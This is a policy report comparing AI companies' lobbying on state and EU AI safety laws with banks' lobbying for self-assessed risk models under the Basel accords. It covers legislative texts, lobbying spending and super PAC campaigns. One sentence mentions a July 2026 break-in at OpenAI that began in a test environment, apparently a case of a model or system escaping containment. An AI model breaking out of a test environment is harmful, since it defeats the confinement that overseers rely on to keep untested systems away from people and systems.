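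A second method is to compare the wording of texts. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions New York borrowed were about 95% identical to California's, and found that New York needed to copy only 12 lines to narrow its definition of an incident. This is very good evidence of where New York got its text, but it doesn't show who wanted those 12 lines in either state. A match between a company's letter and a bill would be stronger evidence of the company's influence.

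Lobbying disclosures show who paid for lobbying and roughly how much, but usually not what the lobbyists asked for. Google's disclosure for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 California bills with no breakdown of its spending, according to LAist.

Interviews can reveal motives, but the people who know most also have reasons to slant their accounts. State Senator Andrew Gounardes told the Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the final RAISE Act. His part in the negotiations makes him a good witness, but he also had concessions to explain.

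The most useful evidence is a statement by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that lawmakers narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Google and Meta weren't among the registered opponents, but both belong to a trade association that was, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, an analysis by a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power. A company can stay neutral in public while its association objects, although an association's position doesn't prove that every member shares it.

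### Six requests and five texts

The table compares six requests with the final texts. "Yes" means the text fits the request, whether or not the request caused it.

| Request | Who made it | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state control over what a framework contains | Anthropic, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No new agency | Anthropic, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | Not at issue | Yes |
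| No fines before harm for a weak framework, only for a dishonest or broken one | Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident | Anthropic, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability that depends on the quality of the framework | Anthropic, 2024 | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| No compulsory audits | Trade associations, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No, but outside evaluation has exemptions | No |

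SB 53 fits five of the six requests, more than any other text. The European rules fit none of them, although companies won other changes to the Code, such as making it optional to assess discrimination.

A "no" doesn't always mean that a request was refused, because Anthropic made its requests to California and may not have repeated them elsewhere. The clearest refusals were of the 15-day deadline, in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and of the trade associations' request to drop the audits from SB 315.

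An outcome that matches a lobbying request may have had another cause. New York's law doesn't require audits, as the trade associations wanted, but the audit requirement had been removed from the sponsors' bill before the legislature passed it in June 2025, months before Hochul began to negotiate.

Anthropic has since dropped some of its requests. When it endorsed SB 53, it left liability out of the improvements it wanted. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wanted governments to have the power to check what companies say about safety, fine those with unsafe practices, and delay or stop the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. That position reverses the first request in the table and probably the third. It may still be consistent with what Anthropic said in 2024, that stricter rules might make sense in two to three years.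 But the three state laws still follow its 2024 position.

### Money spent on lobbying

Technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). That total is weak evidence of their influence on SB 53, because the legislative session that began in December 2024 had more than 50 bills on AI alone (Route Fifty, 2026).

Spending on SB 53 itself seems to have been much smaller. The Public Press found that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying to influence the bill, which it eventually endorsed. Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported about the same amount for all their Sacramento lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* by the campaign group Tech Oversight. CCIA reported $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, reported $40,000. These figures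 don't cover August and September, when lawmakers made the cuts that matter most here.

Anthropic first registered to lobby in Albany in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so the governor was the main person left to persuade. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. This suggests that they cared about the bill but doesn't show which parts they wanted to change.

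OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in Springfield, and Meta put money into at least four races for the Illinois legislature, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

The sums in Washington are larger. Lobbyists there received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, a record for each, Quartz (2026) reported. Google spent $3.57 million that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But OpenAI's disclosure covered copyright and cloud computing, and Anthropic's covered military procurement and health care, so the totals don't show how much either company spent on safety rules or preemption.

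Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO. In the first half of that year, when the drafters were finishing the Code, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common subject. The Code was still the strictest of the five texts, so access and spending don't reliably predict how much of what it wants a company will get.

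### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Some investors and executives also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

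The network wants light national rules that override state laws. Its stated mission includes opposing both policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). It told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026).

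Leading the Future's main target was Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores's loss doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending was effective, since his supporters spent nearly twice as much and voters chose another candidate with similar views on the subject. The loss also came too late to affect any of the five texts. New York had finished its rewrite in March, and the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315. JB Pritzker signed that bill, with its audit provisions, 13 days after Bores lost.

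The threat of such spending could have mattered earlier. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a strategy the crypto industry developed in 2024, in which a committee builds a huge fund, punishes a few opponents and rewards allies in both parties. The strategy works best on politicians who give way before the committee spends anything on their race, and they leave no record of it. Leading the Future's plan to attack Bores became public in late November 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act.

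That threat looks weaker now. Sledge found that by late October 2026 only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most on a competitive race that November in South Carolina, where it unsuccessfully put in $4.8 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) says that crypto's committees have power in Congress largely because lawmakers fear them, and that the committees lost most of their competitive general-election races.

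### What Meta and Anthropic spent

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group focused on California. In July and August 2026, the groups refunded $25 million of Meta's money. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them.

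Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in California's 2026 legislative races. The money came too late to shape SB 53, but the legislators it helped elect will decide whether to strengthen the law. The industry says it is only advocating for itself, as other interest groups do.

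Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit associated with the Public First super PACs. Anthropic says the group can't use either donation to influence elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, many news reports assumed the first donation would pay for campaign advertisements, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a journalist asked. The article argues that the mistake probably helped Public First by making the group look like a richer opponent than it was.

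The restriction doesn't apply to Anthropic's executives or investors. In May, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

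### Gaps in the record

The public doesn't know who asked for most of the late changes to SB 53. The Public Press requested documents on contacts between Scott Wiener's office and industry representatives while the bill was taking shape. Wiener didn't respond, and legislative officials refused to release the documents, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence in the state's Legislative Open Records Act. The documents might show who wanted the words "death or bodily injury", which now exclude most thefts of model weights from three states' reporting rules, but the refusal to release them isn't evidence that a company drafted the amendments.

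New York doesn't disclose the details of negotiations over chapter amendments either, so the main evidence comes from interviews with the sponsors and the two versions of the act.

Disclosure of election money is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. On the other side, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). As of April, its super PACs had disclosed very little about where their money came from.

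### What else could explain the outcomes?

Even without lobbying from companies, Wiener had a good reason to write a narrower bill in 2025, because Newsom had vetoed his previous one, SB 1047, and would have to sign the new one. This explains why SB 53 already lacked a duty of reasonable care in July. The companies may still have had some indirect influence, because Newsom's veto followed months of lobbying against SB 1047 and his main objection resembled the California Chamber of Commerce's.

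The working group's advice, which barely mentioned liability, also explains a lot about the July text, but it can't explain the cuts that followed. The group wanted outside assessment, but the Assembly removed the audits. The group also wanted governments to be able to update their thresholds, and even to replace computing power with a better measure, but the Assembly took away the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. Lobbying is the best explanation for this stage because both changes went against the group's advice and addressed the opponents' objections.

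Threats of federal preemption explain less. A state might pass a lighter law, or copy another state's, to weaken the case for Congress to preempt state laws. But the US Senate had almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state AI laws before the Assembly narrowed SB 53, and Illinois added audits while members of Congress were working on a new preemption bill. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after President Trump's executive order on state AI laws and presented it as defiance, writing that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*). The order may have made her more eager to sign a bill, but it doesn't explain why she wanted a weaker text than the legislature had passed.

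Hochul's own political position probably explains more, as she was running for re-election in 2026. The public wasn't pushing her to weaken the bill, since 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the original, and polls cited by the Public Press put support among New Yorkers at 84%. Campaign donations came from both sides. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October 2025 that raised nearly $250,000 for her, with AI experts and engineers among the guests. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a major backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, which had lobbied against the bill.

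A governor in that position would want credit for a safety law without a long fight with the technology industry. California's text offered both, because another Democratic governor had already signed it and would soon call it "a template for the nation", and the largest developers had shown that they could accept it. Lobbyists in Albany could therefore ask for uniformity with California's law instead of drafting their own amendments, and New York would adopt the changes that the industry had already won in Sacramento.

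## What did banks ask for when they argued for risk sensitivity?

Large banks asked for rules that would base their capital requirements on their own measurements of risk. Like the AI developers who later asked to write their own safety frameworks, they argued that the official rule was too crude and that they understood the risks better than officials did. Supervisors let them use their own models for trading risks in 1996 and, with tighter limits, their own estimates for loans under an accord agreed in 2004. Political scientists disagree about how much influence the banks had on these decisions.

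### The 1988 rule

Banks fund their loans partly with deposits and other debts, which they have to repay, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders absorb the losses first. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 of capital and $92 of debt can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns.

In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) sorted assets into classes with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results, and needed capital of at least 8% of the total. According to G-24 (2023), an intergovernmental group of developing countries, the weight was 0 for lending to governments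 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% for lending to OECD banks, and 100% for lending to ordinary companies.

The Committee deliberately kept the weights simple. It conceded that they involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use them in place of commercial judgement when setting prices. The weights were still more sensitive to risk than a plain ratio of capital to all assets, which would have discouraged banks from holding safe assets.

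Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company. The weight is 100%, so the bank needs 8 of capital, whether the company is a manufacturer with no debts or a struggling airline. The 2004 accord's internal-ratings formula instead sets the weight using the bank's estimate of how likely the company is to default within a year. The table uses illustrative weights that the Bank for International Settlements published with the accord. They are for a loan with an effective maturity of two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% if the company defaulted.

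| Yearly chance of default | Capital under the 1988 rule | Weight under the 2004 formula | Capital under the 2004 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 29.65% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 8 | 92.32% | 7.4 |
| 5% | 8 | 149.86% | 12.0 |
| 20% | 8 | 238.23% | 19.1 |

The two rules require the same capital when the chance of default is a little under 1.3%. Required capital rises much more slowly than the chance of default, partly because it covers only unexpected losses, meaning losses beyond those of an average year. At a 5% chance of default, the bank expects to lose 2.25 a year on such a loan (5% of 45), which it has to cover from interest and reserves.

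### Why crude weights misprice risk

An example with invented earnings shows why bankers complained. After costs and expected losses, the bank earns 0.6 a year on its loan to the strong company and 1.2 on its loan to the weak one, whose chance of default is 5%. Under the 1988 rule, the return on capital is 7.5% for the strong company's loan and 15% for the weak company's, so the bank has a reason to prefer the weak company. Under the 2004 formula, the return is 25% for the strong company's loan and 10% for the weak company's.

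A bank could also move safe loans off its books through securitization, which means bundling loans and selling investors claims on them. It often kept much of the risk, for example by promising to lend to the investors if they ran short of cash. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011), a history that draws on off-the-record interviews with officials and bankers, cites a Federal Reserve researcher's figures showing that by March 1998 the ten largest American banks had securitized non-mortgage loans worth more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. One official told Blom that banks could see from their new risk tools where the rules overstated or understated risk, and so how to "arbitrage the hell out of Basel I."

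Supervisors' own research supported the complaint. In April 1999 a working group of the Committee reported that this kind of arbitrage was "large and growing rapidly" and made banks' capital ratios harder to interpret. The banks were right that the weights were bad, but that didn't mean their own models should replace them, since the Committee could also have written finer weights itself.

Banks also had a financial motive, because equity costs them more than debt. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) points out that a tiny cut in capital requirements could be worth billions to a large bank.

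### Trading risks, 1993 to 1996

The campaign began in 1993, when the Committee proposed stricter rules that would make banks hold capital against market risk, the danger that the prices of their bonds, derivatives and other traded assets would move against them. The Committee's standard method calculated the required capital from features such as an asset's maturity, its credit rating and the type of borrower.

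Bankers thought the proposal was too simple. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large American and European banks, objected that it ignored the most "sophisticated" modelling techniques already in use. The IIF also argued that banks would have too little incentive to improve their risk management, according to *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall, 2009). The Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers, called the new models "much more analytically rigorous than the old rules of thumb".

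These models estimated "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. If a bank owns two assets whose prices usually move in opposite directions, a model can estimate how much gains on one will offset losses on the other, which a fixed table of charges can do only roughly. JP Morgan had been promoting its own version widely since 1994.

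The Committee tested the banks' models before accepting them and found that different models produced quite different charges for the same portfolio, even after the testers had allowed for the obvious causes. It nevertheless endorsed the models in April 1995. Its 1996 amendment let banks use them within strict limits, which set a precedent for banks to calculate part of their own requirement.

### From trading risks to loans

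Banks had much more to gain on loans, but loans were harder to model. A bank can check a daily trading model against about 250 results a year. But if it has 1,000 borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a given year, it should see about one default a year, so it could take many years to find out that the true figure was 0.2%.

The Group of Thirty argued for internal models in a 1997 report. The IIF began lobbying for them in November of that year, claiming that banks' own systems were more sensitive to risk than the 1988 accord's arbitrary weights and were already in use. In 1998 it published a proposal to revise the credit risk rules so that banks could rely on their own models.

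Supervisors were skeptical at first. Tom de Swaan, the Dutch central banker who chaired the Committee, said in February 1998 that the advances in modelling deserved careful study but that "formidable obstacles" remained. Economists at the Bank of England pointed to "significant hurdles" because outsiders couldn't easily see how banks arrived at their ratings. Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems at large American banks were less advanced than people had assumed.

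The Committee decided to renegotiate the accord at its first meeting under William McDonough of the New York Federal Reserve, who replaced de Swaan in June 1998. Its first draft, in June 1999, relied mainly on ratings from agencies such as Moody's and gave only a few paragraphs to banks' internal ratings. The industry was disappointed, and the IIF and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents firms that trade derivatives, pressed for finer risk categories and suggested that internal ratings might be better than the agencies'. Even the main agencies were hesitant about their new role, which Blom attributes to fear that it would attract new competitors.

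In February 2000 the IIF and ISDA published a report stressing that internal credit models were robust and effective in "maximizing shareholder value". The IIF's chairman, Sir John Bond, said that internal ratings would bring capital requirements "more in line with actual risks" and make banks more competitive. According to Lall, every member of the Committee had come to support internal ratings by mid-2000. The second draft, in January 2001, set out two full versions of an internal-ratings approach.

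When the Committee tested the second draft of the new formula, it found that total requirements for large international banks would rise by 24% under the simpler internal-ratings version, 5% under the advanced one, and 18% under the standard approach for banks without their own ratings. The Committee went back to work on the formula and announced that it wanted average requirements to stay near their existing level, with some reward for banks that adopted the more sensitive methods.

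### What supervisors granted and refused

| What the industry wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internal models for trading risk | Allowed in 1996, within strict limits |
| Internal ratings for loans | Allowed in 2004, with the supervisor's approval |
| Full internal models for credit risk | Refused |
| No separate charge for operational risk | Refused, but the charge ended up low |
| No extra charge for credit derivatives | Granted in 2001 |
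| Lower weights for securitized loans | Granted to banks using internal ratings |

A full credit-risk model estimates the losses on a bank's whole loan book, including how likely its borrowers are to default together. The 2004 accord did not let banks set their capital with such a model. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks could use their own measures of the main drivers of credit risk as inputs to the calculation. The Committee wrote the formula itself. A bank could therefore argue that a borrower's chance of default was 0.1%, but not that its loans were so well diversified that it needed only half the capital the formula required.

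In the simpler "foundation" version, banks estimated the chance that a borrower would default, and supervisors supplied other figures, such as the share of a company loan that the bank would then lose. In the advanced version, banks could estimate those figures too.

To use either version, a bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval, according to the BIS. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004) also required banks to document ratings, keep data, run stress tests, audit the system and validate their estimates. Temporary floors limited how far a bank's capital requirement could fall below the level set by the old rules. In the BIS table of adjustment factors, the floor for the advanced version was 90% of that level from the end of 2007 and 80% from the end of 2008. If the old rules required a bank to hold $10 billion in capital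 and its own estimates implied $6 billion, the 80% floor would have kept the requirement at roughly $8 billion.

Banks also failed to keep operational risk out of the accord. Such risks range from earthquakes to rogue traders such as Nick Leeson, whose losses brought down Barings Bank. Bankers said they already dealt with these risks as a normal part of business. The Committee kept the capital charge for operational risk, but Blom judges that by the third draft it was very low and easy to avoid.

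ISDA had more success with credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. It argued that a proposed extra charge, the "w factor", was unjustified because losses on these contracts had been minimal. The Committee dropped the charge in September 2001. The minimal losses were weak evidence because the market was young, and rare but very large losses may not show up for years.

The banks had even more success with securitization. The first draft gave the safest-rated securitized assets a weight of 20%, so a bank would have needed 1.6 of capital for every 100 of these assets it held. The European Securitization Forum, which represented banks active in that market, called the proposed weights for internal-ratings banks "excessive". The final weight was 7% for those banks, or 0.56 of capital per 100, but remained 20% for banks under the standard approach.

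Some concessions had little to do with large banks. Gerhard Schröder, Germany's chancellor, threatened to block the European law implementing the accord if it made borrowing more expensive for small and medium-sized firms. The final formula requires less capital for loans to these firms. At a 1% chance of default, a bank needs capital equal to about 5.8% of a loan to a firm with €5 million in sales, compared with 7.4% for a firm with €50 million. Blom notes that small-business associations started responding to the Committee only after the third draft, so this pressure came from governments first.

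### The dispute over the banks' influence

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, argues that large banks captured the negotiations because they arrived first. Lall used process tracing, which means reconstructing events to check whether the supposed cause was at work. Using Committee documents, press releases and interviews, Lall compared the Committee's first proposals, the industry's requests and the final rules in four cases: internal ratings, credit derivatives, trading models and securitization. The industry got most of what it wanted in all four.

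Much of Lall's evidence concerns access. Charles Dallara, who ran the IIF, and the Committee's chairman agreed in March 1995 to hold confidential talks after meeting at a social occasion. Dallara was also a close friend of McDonough's. Small banks learned what was happening much later. "We didn't get involved until what turned out to be a late stage," an executive of an American community banking association told Lall, by which time the modelling approach was "set in stone". When five large developing countries protested in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

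The Committee had also promised at the start to maintain the overall level of capital. Lall cites a later official study which found that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5% for banks using the advanced approach. Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*, attributes the banks' access to their expertise. Few people outside the largest financial firms knew enough to help write such technical rules, so officials spent time with those who did.

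This is good evidence that late critics had little chance, but it is less clear that early access changed supervisors' minds. Lall's 2012 article says the Committee began seriously considering value-at-risk models after the talks with the IIF in early 1995, but the 2009 version says it was investigating them throughout 1994. The New York Federal Reserve was already one of the main supporters of models when McDonough became chairman, which makes his friendship with Dallara less important. Lall also chose subjects on which the Committee fell short of its aims and left out operational risk, where the industry was less successful.

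*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Kevin Young, 2010) covers a wider range of outcomes. It examines lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States between 1998 and 2004, using process tracing, statistical regression and a method that looks for combinations of conditions under which lobbying succeeds. Young found several important cases of influence, but no single condition was enough to produce it, and the combination that did was fragile. Success depended heavily on whether businesses disagreed with one another.

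*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) examines the claim of capture using archives and interviews with participants. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but access did not always bring influence, and influence sometimes made the rules stricter.

Banks that lobby for stricter rules often want them for their competitors. Banks outside Germany feared that its low risk weights for commercial mortgages would give German banks an advantage. *When Banks Lobby* (2017), which used data on more than 33,000 banks, found similar evidence from the next accord, Basel III. Banks facing tougher rules at home were more likely to lobby the Committee, apparently so that foreign rivals would face the same rules.

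Young is probably right about the accord as a whole, but Lall's account is strongest on the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the change large banks wanted most. The Committee wrote in its second draft that work with industry associations and survey data had been "essential to the development of a risk sensitive IRB approach." Its secretariat had asked the industry for help with the proposals. Even in the public consultation, private financial firms and their associations sent 70% of the 257 responses to that draft.

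Later evidence supports parts of both accounts. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses leaked records of the positions that regulators from five countries took on Basel II and Basel III. Opposition from a country's largest banks raised the probability that its regulator would oppose a rule by 30%, while opposition from smaller banks had no such effect. The link was strongest for regulators who had worked at large banks, which fits Lall's emphasis on personal connections. But the Committee weakened or delayed its proposals on 11 of the 30 issues in the study, so large banks didn't get every proposal weakened, even with connections on the Committee.

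## How far does the comparison with banks hold?

Banks and AI developers made very similar arguments, but they asked the state for different things. Banks wanted supervisors to accept their own estimates of risk as inputs to a binding formula. In 2024, Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own frameworks without needing approval. German banks' estimates turned out too low even though supervisors had approved the models behind them. This is a reason to worry about frameworks that nobody has to approve, although we can't predict from it how developers will behave.

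### Who has compared AI with banking

The most detailed comparison is Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Mehta likens companies' safety frameworks to bank rules that protect individual firms, and argues that AI also needs rules against dangers that build up across the industry. The proposal borrows six mechanisms from Basel III, the accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

One of them is a risk score, which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two factors between 0 and 1: how independently the model can act, and how many systems and people it can reach. If two models have the same computing power and independence, but one has a reach of 0.5 and the other, confined to a test environment, has a reach of 0.05, the first scores ten times as high and needs much stronger safeguards. Mehta adds a minimum reach for very capable models so that confined ones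 don't count as harmless. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in began in a test environment, which suggests that this minimum shouldn't be very small.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares finance with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. Lawfare compares AI companies with the securities firms that regulate themselves through FINRA, an American industry body whose rules need government approval.

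These writers compare the rules and institutions, not the lobbying. The parallels between the banks' letters and the developers' are therefore inferences from the letters, and the lessons for safety frameworks are inferences from the banks' record.

### Four similar claims

Some of the closest matches come from letters about the third draft of the 2004 accord. That draft already let banks use their own ratings for loans, but the Financial Services Roundtable (2003), which represented 100 large American financial companies, objected to its "excessive reliance on detailed, prescriptive rules." The New York Clearing House Association (2003), whose members included Citibank and Bank of America, called the requirements "overly prescriptive." JPMorgan Chase (2007) later made similar complaints about the American version. The table puts their words next to those in Anthropic's August 2024 letter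 to Governor Newsom.

| Claim | A bank or its association | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Firms know best | Banks' internal ratings "accurately measure a transaction's risk" (New York Clearing House Association) | AI companies are "currently better positioned than most other actors" to find effective practices |
| Uniform rules are crude | Under the 1988 accord, "risk weights generally do not vary with risk" (JPMorgan Chase) | Safety regulation could become associated with "burdensome or illogical rules" |
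| Build on leading firms' practice | The Committee should "publish best practices" instead of a rigid rulebook (Financial Services Roundtable) | The bill's protocols are "similar to frameworks adopted by several of the most advanced developers" |
| Rigid rules go out of date | The formulas are "designed with only today's markets in mind" (Financial Services Roundtable) | Regulation should be "very adaptable to rapid change in the field" |

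The Clearing House claimed that banks could measure the risk of certain securitized assets, while Anthropic claimed only that developers were likely to work out which precautions helped. Anthropic's claim is easier to believe, but it gives a regulator less to rely on, because a company can know more than anyone else about safeguards and still have little idea how likely a disaster is. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepts that most of the expertise is inside the companies, but treats this as a problem to fix by creating a market for independent verifiers.

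Banks had a stronger complaint about crude rules than AI developers did, because they could point to two loans with very different risks that required the same capital. Dennis Oakley of Chase Manhattan, the main writer of the derivatives association ISDA's response to an early draft, said "you need to have more granularity," according to American Banker's *Banks Say Basel Capital Plan Lumps Too Many Risk Categories Together*. The closest complaint in AI is that computing power is a poor measure of risk, and trade associations made it more than developers did. Anthropic mostly objected that officials might require the wrong precautions.

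The banks disagreed about how to deal with outdated rules. The Roundtable thought such heavily negotiated rules would be hard to update and might even discourage better risk management. The British Bankers' Association's *BBA/LIBA response to the Third Consultative Document* supported the Committee's plan for an "evolutionary process" to maintain the accord. Anthropic similarly asked in 2025 for regulators who could update SB 53. The banks' rules have been more adaptive than California's, because the Committee has rewritten its accord repeatedly, while only the Legislature can change SB 53's scope.

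The resemblance is poor evidence that developers borrowed their case from banks, because firms in almost any regulated industry could make these four arguments. The Roundtable also asked for a "trust but verify" approach to compliance, and Newsom's working group adopted the same phrase 22 years later, but the phrase is common.

### Access, trade bodies and threats to leave

Banks and AI developers both gained early access to rule-makers. Banks held confidential talks with the Basel Committee's chairman in 1995. AI companies had roughly similar access when the EU held workshops for model providers and when Alex Bores showed them drafts of the RAISE Act. Banks kept their access for years. The Roundtable reported in 2003 that the Federal Reserve's vice chairman had met its members several times within a few weeks, and that regulators had proposed lower capital charges on many commercial property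 loans after hearing from the industry.

But banks didn't get everything they asked for. According to Finextra, the Committee received more than 200 comments on its third draft and agreed to simplify it, but resisted strong pressure to delay the accord. Banks also dealt mainly with specialists, whereas American AI developers had to persuade elected lawmakers and governors, whom safety groups were lobbying too.

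The IIF both lobbied for banks and drafted its own replacement for the credit rules. The Frontier Model Forum is only partly comparable. Lawfare notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it and that it coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no legal authority or government oversight. Most of the associations that fought the state bills were broader technology groups, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In Europe, the Forum looks more like the IIF, since it may help define the "state of the art" there.

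Both campaigns included warnings about competition. JPMorgan Chase objected that a floor in the American rules would keep its capital requirement artificially high until 2011 or later, while its foreign rivals would have no such floor after 2009. The Roundtable warned that some companies might stop being banks, because investment banks, finance companies and insurers could do similar business outside the accord. OpenAI's 2024 warning that engineers might leave California was vaguer. A developer also can't escape SB 53 by calling itself something else, because the law applies according to computing power and revenue.

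Banks also sought a form of deemed compliance. The Clearing House asked for "host country deference to home country determinations," so that a bank operating in ten countries would answer mainly to one supervisor. OpenAI's 2025 request to California was similar, but a bank's home supervisor could order it to raise more capital, while the federal agreements OpenAI was referring to were voluntary.

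### What each industry wanted from the state

A bank that wanted to use its own ratings first had to convince its supervisor that they were good. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the process in Germany. The bank submitted a plan, showed that it had used each model internally for at least three years, and waited for approval of one group of loans at a time. It then had to validate the models every year. If SB 53 worked this way, the fictional Larkspur would have to show an official that its afternoon of testing gave reliable results before it could use them to justify a release.

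Even the banks' most flexible proposal involved more supervision than SB 53 does. The Roundtable wanted the accord to rely less on formulas and more on "Pillar II", under which banks develop their own models and examiners scrutinize the results. It accepted that this discretion should be "subject to thorough supervisory oversight." This proposal was the closest the banks came to asking for a framework-based law, but no one in California, New York or Illinois has the examiner's job of deciding whether an AI developer's methods are good enough.

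The two industries took nearly opposite positions on disclosure. Anthropic thought publishing safety practices would have "very few downsides." The Clearing House thought a large volume of technical data would mislead investors, and JPMorgan Chase was "strongly opposed" to publishing a breakdown of its capital for operational risk. Banks were used to private supervision and didn't want the public to see much more, while developers in 2024 already published their frameworks but didn't want the state to judge them.

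They also disagreed about how long the rules should be, at least at first. By 2003 the draft accord's capital calculations ran to nearly 200 pages, and banks had to meet more than 50 requirements to use the most advanced method for loans. One Roundtable member expected to spend $70 million to $100 million on its systems. The Roundtable's complaint about complexity was fair, but large banks had helped cause it by campaigning for finer distinctions between risks. Anthropic's version of SB 1047 would have been shorter from the start. That would have reduced paperwork, but some of the banks' paperwork allowed supervisors to reject bad models.

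A bigger difference is that banks had data, because companies default every year and a bank can eventually compare its forecasts with what happened. Touzet and colleagues point out that there is little historical data on AI, and that capability tests are only one input to a risk estimate. If Larkspur finds that its model can help a biology graduate make a pathogen, it still doesn't know how many graduates will try or how many would succeed. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) found that no framework stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it planned to estimate that risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies' risk thresholds are often implied by their responses, such as delaying a release, rather than based on measured harm.

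The gap is smaller for the disasters that bank supervisors fear most. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite data showing that a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis one year in 43, and argue that each crisis is unique in its details. Supervisors can learn fairly little about such a crisis from thousands of ordinary defaults. AI developers are even worse off, because they are trying to prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

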